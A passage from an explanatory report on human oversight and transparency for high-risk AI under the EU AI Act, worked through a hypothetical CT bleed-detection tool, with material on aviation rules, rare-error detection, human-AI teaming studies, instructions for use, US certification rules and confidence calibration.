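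The classes apply only to aviation, but they are a useful check on other systems because they depend on what people actually do. The CT software would be at Level 1 if it only showed a flag beside the image, and at Level 2 if it reordered the queue by itself. If the hospital stopped reading unflagged scans, the software would move to Level 3 without any change to its code, because it would in effect decide those 865 cases alone.

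EASA's requirements are still proposals. On 10 November 2025, the agency published draft specifications on AI trustworthiness, which its consultation page describes as a response to the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 13 and 14. The Act's requirements reach aviation through its own sector law, as they now do for machinery. The draft covers AI that assists people or works cooperatively with them (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. For Level 3, EASA has only a draft concept paper, which it opened for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

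According to the conference paper, placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It also proposes that an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output without that check, the tool would need qualification in proportion to the risk. By the same logic, the hospital would need much stronger proof of the CT software's accuracy for scans that nobody reads than for scans that a radiologist reads anyway.

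### What the hours buy

Suppose a radiologist needs three minutes to read a scan, less than the five assumed earlier for a formal second check. The hospital can then compare three ways of dividing the work.

| What the radiologist reads | Scans a month | Hours a month | False alerts included (of 45) | Missed bleeds included (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scan | 1,000 | 50 | 45 | 10 |
| Alerts only | 135 | under 7 | 45 | 0 |
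| Alerts and a random 10% of cleared scans | about 222 | about 11 | 45 | about 1 |

Reading only the alerts saves 43 hours but leaves ten patients with an undiagnosed bleed. If the radiologist corrects every false alert, those ten are the only errors in the hospital's 1,000 results for the month, so the overall accuracy of 99% looks excellent.

The 10% audit takes a little over four hours and on average includes one missed bleed. In about one month in three it will include none (0.9 to the power of 10 is 0.35), even though the software has performed as usual. Over many months such an audit can show whether the software is getting worse, but it leaves about nine of the ten patients with missed bleeds unprotected.

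The hospital had someone read every scan before it bought the software, so the 50 hours are not extra work, and they come to less than two hours a day. They are tempting to cut because finding each bleed among the cleared scans takes more than four hours of reading, compared with four and a half minutes among the alerts. A hospital could reasonably decide either way about whether an early diagnosis justifies four hours of a radiologist's time. It should make that decision openly, because otherwise radiologists will make it themselves by skimming on busy nights.

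Monthly totals also don't show busy periods. If 12 scans arrive within half an hour, one radiologist needs 36 minutes to read them, even if no phone calls interrupt. A task analysis has to cover that half-hour as well as the average day.

### Why rare errors are hard to see

The arithmetic so far holds only if radiologists see every bleed in the scans they read. But people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which is a separate problem from the loss of vigilance over time that Mackworth measured. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in a hundred did.

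Some of those misses may have happened because people pressed the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, and the effect largely disappeared.

However, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar pattern among specialists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap, but this is the closest of the three studies to the hospital's problem.

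Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to monitoring, explains the effect without assuming that anyone is careless. A person who wants to keep the total cost of errors low should report a bleed when

likelihood ratio > (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here p is the share of scans that show a bleed, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the image would be with a bleed than without one. If both errors are equally harmful, the threshold for reporting is 9 when one scan in ten shows a bleed, and about 86 among the cleared scans, so a faint sign that justifies a report in the first case would not justify one in the second. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold among the cleared scans falls below 1, and the radiologist should report even weak signs. But radiologists learn how rare bleeds are from every scan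 they read, while they seldom learn of a miss, and then only late.

Missed bleeds are rare among the cleared scans because the software has already flagged most of the bleeds. More sensitive software would make them even rarer. At 99% sensitivity, only one of 856 cleared scans would contain a bleed. The missed bleeds are probably also fainter, since the software failed to detect them. One remedy is to have radiologists read all scans in one mixed list before they see the software's result, which keeps the rate of bleeds at one in ten. This conflicts with moving flagged scans to the front of the queue, because a scan's position would then reveal the result.

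Supervising the queue is harder for someone who is also doing other work. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system in a flight simulation. Participants detected its failures well when monitoring was their only task, but missed many more when they also had to steer and manage fuel, especially if the automation had been consistently reliable. A senior radiologist who reads scans while supervising the queue therefore needs an alarm when the software stops, because a status message in the corner of the screen is easy to overlook.

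### Do people add anything?

Even a well-designed human role may not improve on the software alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, measured in standard deviations), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is the usual arrangement in human oversight.

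When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study that used the same design for both. On bird photographs, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 81%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time but people only 55%, and together they reached 69%. They think this is likely because people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

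Most of those systems were not generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI and found much the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone, and the results varied widely. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the team checked only 30 papers at each stage. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. That favours dividing the work over having a person repeat it, although the team stresses that the finding is a correlation.

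*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) argues that these averages are too pessimistic. It re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. Synergy was somewhat higher in those conditions (g = 0.12, against −0.17 without feedback), but neither figure differs clearly from zero, and no experiment directly compared feedback with no feedback. The objection is fair, since a radiologist works with the same tool for years. But that experience helps only if radiologists find out which of their patients had a bleed, and many hospitals would have to set up a routine for that.

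For oversight, how people perform on the cases the AI gets wrong matters more than their average performance. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports those cases separately. In its main data set, 667 people answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two older language models. Accuracy rose by 16 points with the weaker model and 24 with the stronger, and people improved even on questions that the model could not solve by itself. In the other data set, of 1,621 people, some received an answer and an explanation from the AI but could not reply to it. On every item that the AI got wrong, they did worse than people who received no advice.

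The CT software also gives one-way advice. Even sensible trust leads to some loss of this kind, because anyone who follows a mostly accurate adviser will sometimes make a mistake by doing so. But a provider still can't assume that radiologists will find as many of the ten missed bleeds with the software as they would without it.

Radiologists can also go wrong by trusting the software too little. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes research in which a highly capable tool did not measurably improve radiologists' performance. They gave its predictions too little weight and overlooked that it often used the same information they did. Suppose a radiologist and the software each miss 10 of the 100 bleeds. About one bleed would escape both if their errors were unrelated, but all 10 would if they missed the same faint ones.

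### When the system is the better judge

Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* on a Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening with about 106,000 women. The software marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. Radiologists working this way found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown 44% less reading work, even though at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

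*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compared the company's diagnostic system with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%.

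Neither study measured what an overseer contributes. The Swedish trial had no group in which AI read the images alone, and Microsoft compared its system with physicians but did not test physicians supervising it. Even so, the gap on ordinary emergency cases is large enough that it should be taken into account.

The system gets 83 of every 100 hard cases right and 17 wrong. A physician who replaced its answer at every disagreement would reduce the number of right answers to 36. A more selective physician corrects some share *h* of the wrong answers and spoils some share *f* of the right ones, which improves the total only if 17*h* is greater than 83*f*. A physician who spoils one right answer in ten therefore has to correct nearly half of the wrong ones to keep the total from falling. For the CT software, with 945 right results and 55 wrong ones, *h* has to be about 17 times *f* to break even.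 This calculation gives a missed bleed and a false alert equal weight, so a hospital would have to weight the errors by the harm they do.

A person should still oversee such a system, because they may have information that the system lacks, for example that the scan belongs to another patient or that the patient had brain surgery last month. The overseer can check for such problems without being better at diagnosis than the software. When the overseer disagrees with the system only about what the image shows, the hospital could require a second specialist or a repeat scan before anyone overrides the result, which should lower *f*. Systemic oversight also becomes more important. A safety officer who can't read a CT scan can still see from later diagnoses that the number of missed bleeds has doubled.

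In hiring, where no later fact shows who was right, the overseer's main contribution may be to judge whether the criteria are fair, which a higher accuracy score doesn't show. Hospitals still need people who can take over when the software fails, and Gaube and colleagues share Bainbridge's concern about fading skills.

### When nobody can step in in time

An intervention works only if the overseer can notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act before the harm is done. In a car about to crash, the driver may have only a second or two. The CT software can also leave too little time. Suppose an unflagged scan shows a bleed that needs treatment within an hour, but unflagged scans wait three hours on a busy night. Even a radiologist who reads every scan perfectly will find the bleed too late. The software adds to the delay by moving flagged scans ahead of that one.

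The best solution is usually to redesign the process to give people enough time. The hospital could set a limit of 40 minutes on how long any scan may wait, whatever the software's result. In other systems, the provider can make the AI wait for confirmation before it does anything irreversible, as long as the delay doesn't itself cause harm.

If that isn't possible, the provider can restrict the use. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA said it would not initially accept machine learning in the most safety-critical components, because there was not yet a way to show that they met some of its objectives. It planned to revisit the limit as experience grew. Under a similar restriction, the CT software could move scans up the queue but never remove one from the reading list.

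The remaining option is to rely on technical safeguards, such as automatic limits on what the system may do or an independent check that blocks suspect outputs. Gaube and colleagues think that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems made up of several interacting AI agents, and that these systems may need guardrails before deployment. Errors in such systems can start long before anyone sees them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs and found that the typical error started less than a fifth of the way through. Safeguards can also fail, sometimes for the same reason as the system they protect. For example, a second algorithm trained on the same scans as the CT software may well miss the same bleeds.

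In each case the provider has to stop counting the overseer in its risk analysis as a protection against harms that nobody could prevent in time. If the risk is too high without that protection, the provider should exclude the use from the system's intended purpose. On the numbers in this example, clearing scans without a human reader would leave about ten bleeds a month undiagnosed, so the provider should exclude that use.

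## Writing the instructions for use

If the provider of the CT software rules out using it to clear scans without a human reader, the provider must state this in the instructions for use. Article 26 of the European Commission's text requires the hospital to follow those instructions, base its monitoring of the software on them, and use them in any data protection impact assessment. A provider can therefore protect itself by adding warnings, each of which the hospital must then obey. Article 13(2) requires the instructions to be concise and complete, which is hard to do for every reader in a single document.

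### What each item has to let the reader do

Article 13(3), in the European Commission's current text, sets the minimum contents of the instructions for use. Judging each entry by what somebody can do after reading it is more useful than treating the list as headings to fill in. The entries for the CT software are invented.

| Article 13(3) item | What the reader must be able to do | Example for the CT software |
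|---|---|---|
| (a) Provider's identity and contact details | Reach someone who can act on a fault | A number that staff answer at night |
| (b)(i) Intended purpose | Tell whether a planned use falls inside it | "Adults with a suspected bleed. Not for children. A radiologist must read every scan." |
| (b)(ii) Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, and what affects them | Predict how many errors to expect locally | Counts per 1,000 scans, with the test hospitals and their share of bleeds |
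| (b)(iii) Circumstances that create risks, including misuse | Recognise the situation and prevent it | "Unflagged scans wait longer in a busy queue. Set a maximum wait." |
| (b)(iv) Ability to provide information that explains the output | Know what an explanation covers | "The outline shows where the suspect area is, not why the software marked it." |
| (b)(v) Performance for particular groups | Judge whether the results apply to local patients | Bleeds found and missed in each age group |
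| (b)(vi) Input data, or relevant facts about training and test data | Check that local scans qualify | Scanner models and the maximum slice thickness |
| (b)(vii) Information for interpreting the output | Give a flag, or its absence, the right weight | "No flag does not rule out a bleed." |
| (c) Changes planned in advance | Know which updates call for a fresh local check | "The yearly update may change the number of flags." |
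| (d) Human oversight measures | Assign and staff them | Who reads which scans, and the minutes each scan takes |
| (e) Hardware, lifetime and maintenance | Budget and schedule the work | Server needs, a monthly image-quality check, the date support ends |
| (f) Logs | Retrieve the record of one case | Steps for exporting a patient's results |

Some of these items come with qualifiers. For example, the provider has to report results for particular groups only "when appropriate". If it leaves out results for patients over 80, it should be able to explain why.

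Performance figures also need sample sizes. Suppose the provider's test included 100 bleeds and the software found 90. Allowing for chance, the true sensitivity could plausibly be between 83% and 94%, so in a hospital the software might miss from 6 to 17 bleeds per 100. If only ten of the test bleeds were in patients over 80 and the software found nine, the range for that group would be about 60% to 98%. A geriatric ward would therefore learn very little from the statement "90% sensitive in all age groups", even if it accurately summarised the test.

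Users also need to know what an output measures to interpret it. In a letter to the US health department, the California Department of Justice (2026) cites a tool that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that the tool used health costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had lower costs because they had less access to care, so the tool underestimated how ill they were. Instructions that described the score as "expected cost" instead of "risk" would have given buyers a chance to notice the problem.

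### A figure that is true at one hospital and misleading at another

"Sensitivity 90%, specificity 95%" satisfies the letter of item (b)(ii), but a radiologist looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. That is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common bleeds are:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

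Prevalence here means the share of scans that show a bleed. At 10% prevalence, the formula gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or 67%. At 2%, it gives 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or about 27%. Counts per 1,000 scans make it easier to see why the result drops.

| Per 1,000 scans | Test set, half with bleeds | Hospital at 10% | Hospital at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 450 | 90 | 18 |
| False alerts | 25 | 45 | 49 |
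| Missed bleeds | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| Correct clearances | 475 | 855 | 931 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 95% | 67% | 27% |
| Unflagged scans that hide a bleed | 1 in 10 or 11 | 1 in 87 | 1 in 467 |
| Overall accuracy | 92.5% | 94.5% | 94.9% |

The software is identical in all three columns. False alerts barely change between the two hospitals because nearly all scans in both are free of bleeds, but correct alerts fall from 90 to 18. A provider that tested on a balanced set could truthfully advertise that 95% of alerts were correct, yet the hospital where 2% of scans show a bleed would find that almost three in four were wrong. Its radiologists might conclude that the software was broken and start dismissing correct alerts too. Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it rises slightly as the share of correct alerts falls.

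A usable entry in the instructions might read:

> In our test, 100 of every 1,000 scans showed a bleed. The software flagged 90 of these and missed 10. It also flagged 45 scans without a bleed, so about two in three flags were correct. If only 20 of every 1,000 scans at your hospital show a bleed, you can expect about 18 correct flags, 49 false ones and 2 missed bleeds per 1,000 scans. About one flag in four will then be correct.

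The hospital can estimate its own prevalence from last year's radiology reports.

Counts help people reason, though less than their advocates sometimes suggest. In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences* (1998), Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 physicians diagnostic problems. The physicians answered correctly 10% of the time when the problems used probabilities and 46% of the time when they used counts. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled many such experiments, mostly on people who weren't doctors, and found a smaller rise, from about 4% to 24%. Most people still got the answer wrong with counts, so the provider should do the calculation for them and print "about two in three".

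The table also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same across hospitals, but they may differ. A hospital where only 2% of scans show a bleed probably scans many people with minor injuries, whose bleeds may be smaller and harder to detect. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis warning model on about 27,700 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model scored 0.63 for separating patients with sepsis from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Adjusting for prevalence would not have predicted these results, so a hospital should check the provider's figures on its own scans before relying on them.

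### Who reads what

The buyer, the overseer and the affected person need different information. A hospital's purchasing committee has weeks to compare products and needs to know the test populations, results by group, staffing needs and the plan for updates, so a full manual suits it. A radiologist has a few minutes for each scan and needs to know only whether the result applies to this patient and how far to trust it, so that information belongs on the reading screen.

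The one-page summary falls between the two. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell and colleagues proposed a general version, a short document giving a model's intended use, test data, results by group and caveats. Sendak and colleagues (2020) designed a "model facts" label for clinicians, using a sepsis model as the example. Such a page can help a department head decide whether the software suits a new clinic. But a page this short may leave out what the buyer most needs to check, and a radiologist is unlikely to open it at night. The provider would do best to write the full manual, derive the other two from it, and update all three whenever the software changes.

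Research on manuals supports putting critical facts on the screen. *Paradox of the Active User* (Carroll and Rosson, 1987) argues that people want to get on with their work and skip instructions even when reading them would save time. *Life Is Too Short to RTFM* (Blackler et al., 2016) reports that most people surveyed didn't read the manuals for consumer products. The survey figures won't carry over directly to radiologists, who get training that consumers do not. Even so, a warning that appears only deep in the manual is unlikely to be a reliable safety measure.

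### Notices to affected people

Affected people never see the instructions for use. Instead, three provisions of the Act give some of them other information.

- Under Article 26(11), a deployer whose Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about people must tell them that they are subject to it. An employer that ranks job applications with AI would have to tell the applicants.
- Article 50 covers certain systems whether or not they are high-risk. It requires, for example, that people know when they are talking to a chatbot and that deployers disclose deepfakes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) give 2 August 2026 as the start date, so these duties already apply.
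- Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer to explain a decision based on the output of most kinds of Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

A patient in the CT scanner gets none of these, because the software is high-risk through the product route and doesn't interact with patients. Medical and data protection law may still require the hospital to give the patient some information.

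A rejected applicant could receive a notice like this: "Software ranked your application. A recruiter read it and made the decision. To question the result, write to this address." The statement about the recruiter has to be true. If the recruiter opened only the top 20 applications, the notice should say that the ranking decided which applications anyone read.

### Do providers supply the information?

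Public documents on AI medical devices have large gaps in both Europe and the United States. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* examined the public information on 14 radiology products in one of the EU's higher risk classes for medical devices. Most had no public information on how the provider had collected its training data or which patients the data came from, and four had no published validation results. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, a 2026 comparison of products, had to rely partly on what vendors reported, because detailed information on the functions of approved products isn't public. Eudamed, the EU's planned public register of medical devices, was not yet filled and would lack details on functions and validation even once filled.

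The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for each device it clears. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 95.5% of summaries for AI devices did not report study participants' demographics, and 91.3% did not report an assessment of bias. More recent summaries are somewhat better. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 15.5% of the summaries for the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 reported race or ethnicity. Fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, which are needed to work out a table like the one above. Only 16.7% reported a plan for changes agreed in advance, the American counterpart of item (c), though a provider that plans no such changes has nothing to report.

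These audits measured publicly available information, but Article 13 concerns what the deployer receives, and a hospital may get a fuller manual after signing a contract. The California Department of Justice has evidence that many hospitals don't get enough information. In 2022 it began asking hospitals in the state how they checked commercial decision tools for racial and ethnic bias. Many relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally knew little about how vendors had built their models and reported that vendors often withheld important information as proprietary.

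Voluntary model cards have a similar weakness. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed about 32,000 of them on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, while the sections on limitations and evaluation, which an overseer would need, were among the most neglected.

### The American rule on source attributes

The United States tried to make such information compulsory for part of the market, but has now decided to stop. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all non-federal American acute care hospitals use certified products. A 2024 rule, HTI-1, set conditions for certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert. From January 2025, users had to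 have access to 31 "source attributes" of the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These included the tool's developer and funder, intended population, training data, known risks and validation results. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks and keep the information up to date.

In December 2025, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, including the "model card" requirements, and revising seven. The final rule, HTI-5, is milder but still drops the model cards. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it removes 14 criteria, keeps 39 intact and ends the related risk management duties. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), says the rule was published on 28 October 2026 and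 has a main effective date of 28 December. As of early December 2026, the source-attribute duty therefore remains formally in force for a few more weeks.

ONC argued in its proposal that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes, and that there was no public evidence of even one doctor, nurse or administrator opening them. The California Department of Justice replied that providers it had spoken to wanted understandable information from vendors. It also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of roughly 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The department argued that if model cards are hard to use, they should be improved.

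The survey shows that people want the information but doesn't show that they use it. ONC's argument is also weak, because a lack of published evidence after about a year is weak support when hardly anyone has looked for any. Developers could have counted how often users opened the attributes, and a few months of those counts would have been more useful than either argument.

Nonalgorithmic reports that most public commenters opposed the removal, and that some argued the real readers were a hospital's purchasing, governance and safety teams. This is plausible and fits the division of readers described above. Information that a radiologist never reads can still stop a hospital from buying the wrong product. American hospitals that want the 31 attributes will now have to write them into their contracts, which is probably easier for a large hospital group than for a small rural hospital. The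 EU is moving the other way, with Article 13 due to apply to the CT software in August 2028.

### Do readers understand it?

Most of the studies of AI labels have asked patients. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a survey experiment with about 1,340 participants, 84.2% agreed that the label was easy to understand, although about a quarter found reading it too mentally demanding. Participants were rating their own understanding, and *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* gives reason to doubt such ratings. Patients in that study struggled to understand what a numeric risk meant in practice, or why one tool recommended a mental health referral above 30%, and one asked what would happen to "those people in the middle".

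Participants in *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* wanted to know about accuracy and limitations, and wanted the risk of false results explained in context. Some expected their clinicians to talk them through the label. Before giving patients these labels, a hospital should therefore check that its clinicians can explain the figures and allow extra time for these conversations.

Writers can find out whether people understand a text by having them use it. EU medicines law already requires something similar for the leaflets in medicine packages. The European Commission's 2009 guideline on the readability of these leaflets suggests asking about 20 people to find and explain particular facts. The test succeeds if 90% can find a given fact and 90% of those can show that they understand it, or about 16 of the 20.

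A provider could test the instructions for the CT software in much the same way:

1. Recruit people from each group of readers, such as radiologists and purchasing staff, who had no part in writing the text.
2. Give each group the format it will actually get. Radiologists should see the screen, not a printed manual on a quiet afternoon.
3. Ask questions that require a decision. "What is the specificity?" tests only whether someone can find a number. "Your hospital sees 20 bleeds in 1,000 scans. Of the next 100 flags, about how many will be correct?" tests whether they can use it.
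4. Include cases where the right answer is to stop, such as a scan of a child.
5. Record the wrong answers and the reasons people give, rewrite the text, and test it on new people.

The pass mark for leaflets allows four readers in 20 to fail, which is too many when a life depends on the facts. Even if all 20 readers answer correctly, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% because the sample is so small. A good result also shows only that people can use the text when asked to. Final testing of the whole system is needed to show whether they act on it during a busy shift.

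### What the standards add

Two standards deal with transparency. The European one, prEN 18229-2, belongs to the same series as the draft on oversight. According to its abstract on StandICT.eu, a website that lists technology standards, it too is meant for every sector, so it probably can't specify which facts a radiologist needs on the screen. It had not appeared in final form by October 2026. Once it is harmonised, systems that meet it would be presumed to conform with the parts of Article 13 it covers.

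The international standard, ISO/IEC 12792, went to a formal vote that closed in August 2025. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) describes it as a taxonomy that defines the pieces of information a provider might give and relates them to what different readers need. The 2024 draft sorts them into levels, including the system's social and environmental context, the system itself and the model inside it. At the system level, it separates "functional limitations" from "precluded uses". This distinction is useful for the CT software because radiologists can work around poor performance on very small bleeds, whereas the hospital must prevent use on children. A taxonomy can help a writer notice a missing item, but a provider could still fill in every heading with sentences that readers don't understand.

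### Signs that the instructions have failed

The easiest failure to spot is a performance claim that doesn't describe the patients the system was tested on. "95% accurate" means little until the reader knows whose scans the provider used, how many there were, where they came from and how many showed a bleed. Some claims are false. The California Department of Justice cites a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI developer over false claims about its products.

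Some instructions state limits too generally to act on. "Performance may vary with image quality" applies to any imaging product and doesn't help a radiologist decide whether to disregard a particular result. "Do not use the result if the patient moved during the scan" is more useful because it names a condition the radiologist can see. If the provider doesn't know at what point performance drops, it should test for that before sale or say plainly which scans it has no results for.

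The most serious failure is using a warning in place of a design change. Article 9(5) of the Act requires providers first to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to add controls for those that remain. Providers must also inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. Suppose the instructions include the warning "Do not delay reading unflagged scans" while the software keeps moving those scans to the back of the queue. To comply, the radiologist has to work against the queue order all night. A waiting-time limit built into the queue would protect patients even if nobody had read the warning.

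## Presenting outputs, uncertainty and explanations

A radiologist who never opens the manual still looks at the screen, so what the provider displays there probably matters more for oversight than most of the instructions. After analysing a scan, the CT software could display the words "bleed suspected", a list of possible findings, or an outline around a bright patch. It could add "87%", "high confidence" or a written reason. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers can interpret the output correctly, but it doesn't specify which display achieves that.

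| What the screen shows | Oversight task it serves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict: "bleed suspected" | Deciding which scan to open first | A borderline case looks the same as an obvious one |
| Ranked list: bleed, calcium deposit, image fault | Considering alternatives | People settle on the first item or assume the list is complete |
| Highlighted evidence: an outline on the image | Checking one flag | The outline draws attention away from a second bleed elsewhere |
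| Confidence as a number: "87%" | Deciding how closely to check a case | The number looks exact even when it is wrong |
| Confidence as a band: "high" | Sorting many cases quickly | Each reader has a different idea of "high" |
| Abstention: "no result" | Taking over cases the software can't handle | The remaining results look safer than they are |
| Features: a heat map or a list of factors | Spotting a gross fault, such as reliance on a mark outside the skull | A sensible-looking area can accompany a wrong answer |
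| Examples: similar past scans with known diagnoses | Judging an unusual case | The scans may be alike in ways that don't matter medically |
| Counterfactual: "without the career gap, this applicant would rank 12th, not 40th" | Checking whether the criteria are fair | Many changes could alter the result, and the screen shows only one |
| Written reasons | Following an argument step by step | Fluent reasons can support a wrong answer, and may not describe how the model reached it |

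The right form of explanation depends on the user's task. Someone who only has to decide the order in which scans are read can work from the system's classification alone, while a radiologist deciding whether to reject a flag needs to see the suspect area of the scan. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, suits hiring because it can show a recruiter that an applicant was penalised for a career gap. The recruiter can object to that penalty without knowing which applicant would have done the job best.

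### Confidence and calibration

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, about 80% of the flags marked 80% should be correct. Suppose the CT software gives each of its 135 monthly flags one of three confidence figures, and the hospital later compares the flags with the final diagnoses.

| Confidence shown | Flags | Correct flags | Share correct |
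|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 50% | 35 | 9 | 26% |

The top figure is accurate, but the other two are too high. A radiologist who believes the "50%" will treat a one-in-four chance as an even one. The provider can change the labels to match the observed shares without retraining the software. It would need more than a month of data, because with 57 of 60 flags correct, the true share could plausibly be from 86% to 98%.

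Confidence labels that are accurate in one hospital may be wrong in another. If only 2% of scans showed a bleed, the group marked "95%" would contain about 11 correct flags and 3 false ones per 1,000 scans, so those flags would be right about 78% of the time.

Besides being well calibrated, confidence has to be higher for right outputs than for wrong ones. Software that marked every flag "67%" would be perfectly calibrated in the first hospital, but the figure wouldn't help anyone decide which flags to check.

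*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested whether a language model's confidence is reliable enough to decide when a person should take over. The questions ranged from general knowledge to spotting deception. The model, GPT-5-mini, answered each question 20 times and rated its own confidence, which the researchers then recalibrated. When that confidence was low, people recruited online gave the final answer. The best version of this method was right 69.3% of the time, against 68.9% for the model alone, but the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from zero.

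There was little to gain, because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The confidence figures also failed to identify those questions, since the figures were similar for right and wrong answers. On the deception questions, they were no better than chance. A provider that plans to send "low-confidence cases" to an overseer should therefore first check how many of the system's errors have low confidence.

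Abstention is most useful when it covers errors that nobody would otherwise look for. Suppose the CT software gave "no result" for 65 of its 865 unflagged scans because their scores were borderline, and those 65 contained six of the ten missed bleeds. At three minutes a scan, a radiologist reading the 65 would find a bleed about every half hour on average. The other 800 scans would contain four bleeds, and finding each would take an average of ten hours. The radiologist would know where to look first, but would also be more tempted to skim the 800, since only one in 200 of them would contain a bleed.

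### Why fluent text says little about certainty

A language model may give no confidence figure, and the reader may then judge its answer by how assured the text sounds. That is a poor guide, because a model can write equally smooth sentences whether or not its answer is right.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess when they lack the correct answer to a factual question. The firm takes the questions that a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

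Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 40, one answers 60% incorrectly and the other 5%, and both decline to answer the rest. The first model gives 24 wrong answers, more than a quarter of all the answers it gives, while the second gives two, or about one in 30. The reader could see equally confident prose from both.

The firm's test covers factual knowledge, so it doesn't show how often a model would guess about a CT scan. A provider that builds on a language model has to measure the guessing rate on its own task, and measure it again when it changes models, because the new one may guess more often.

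### An explanation has to make errors easier to recognise

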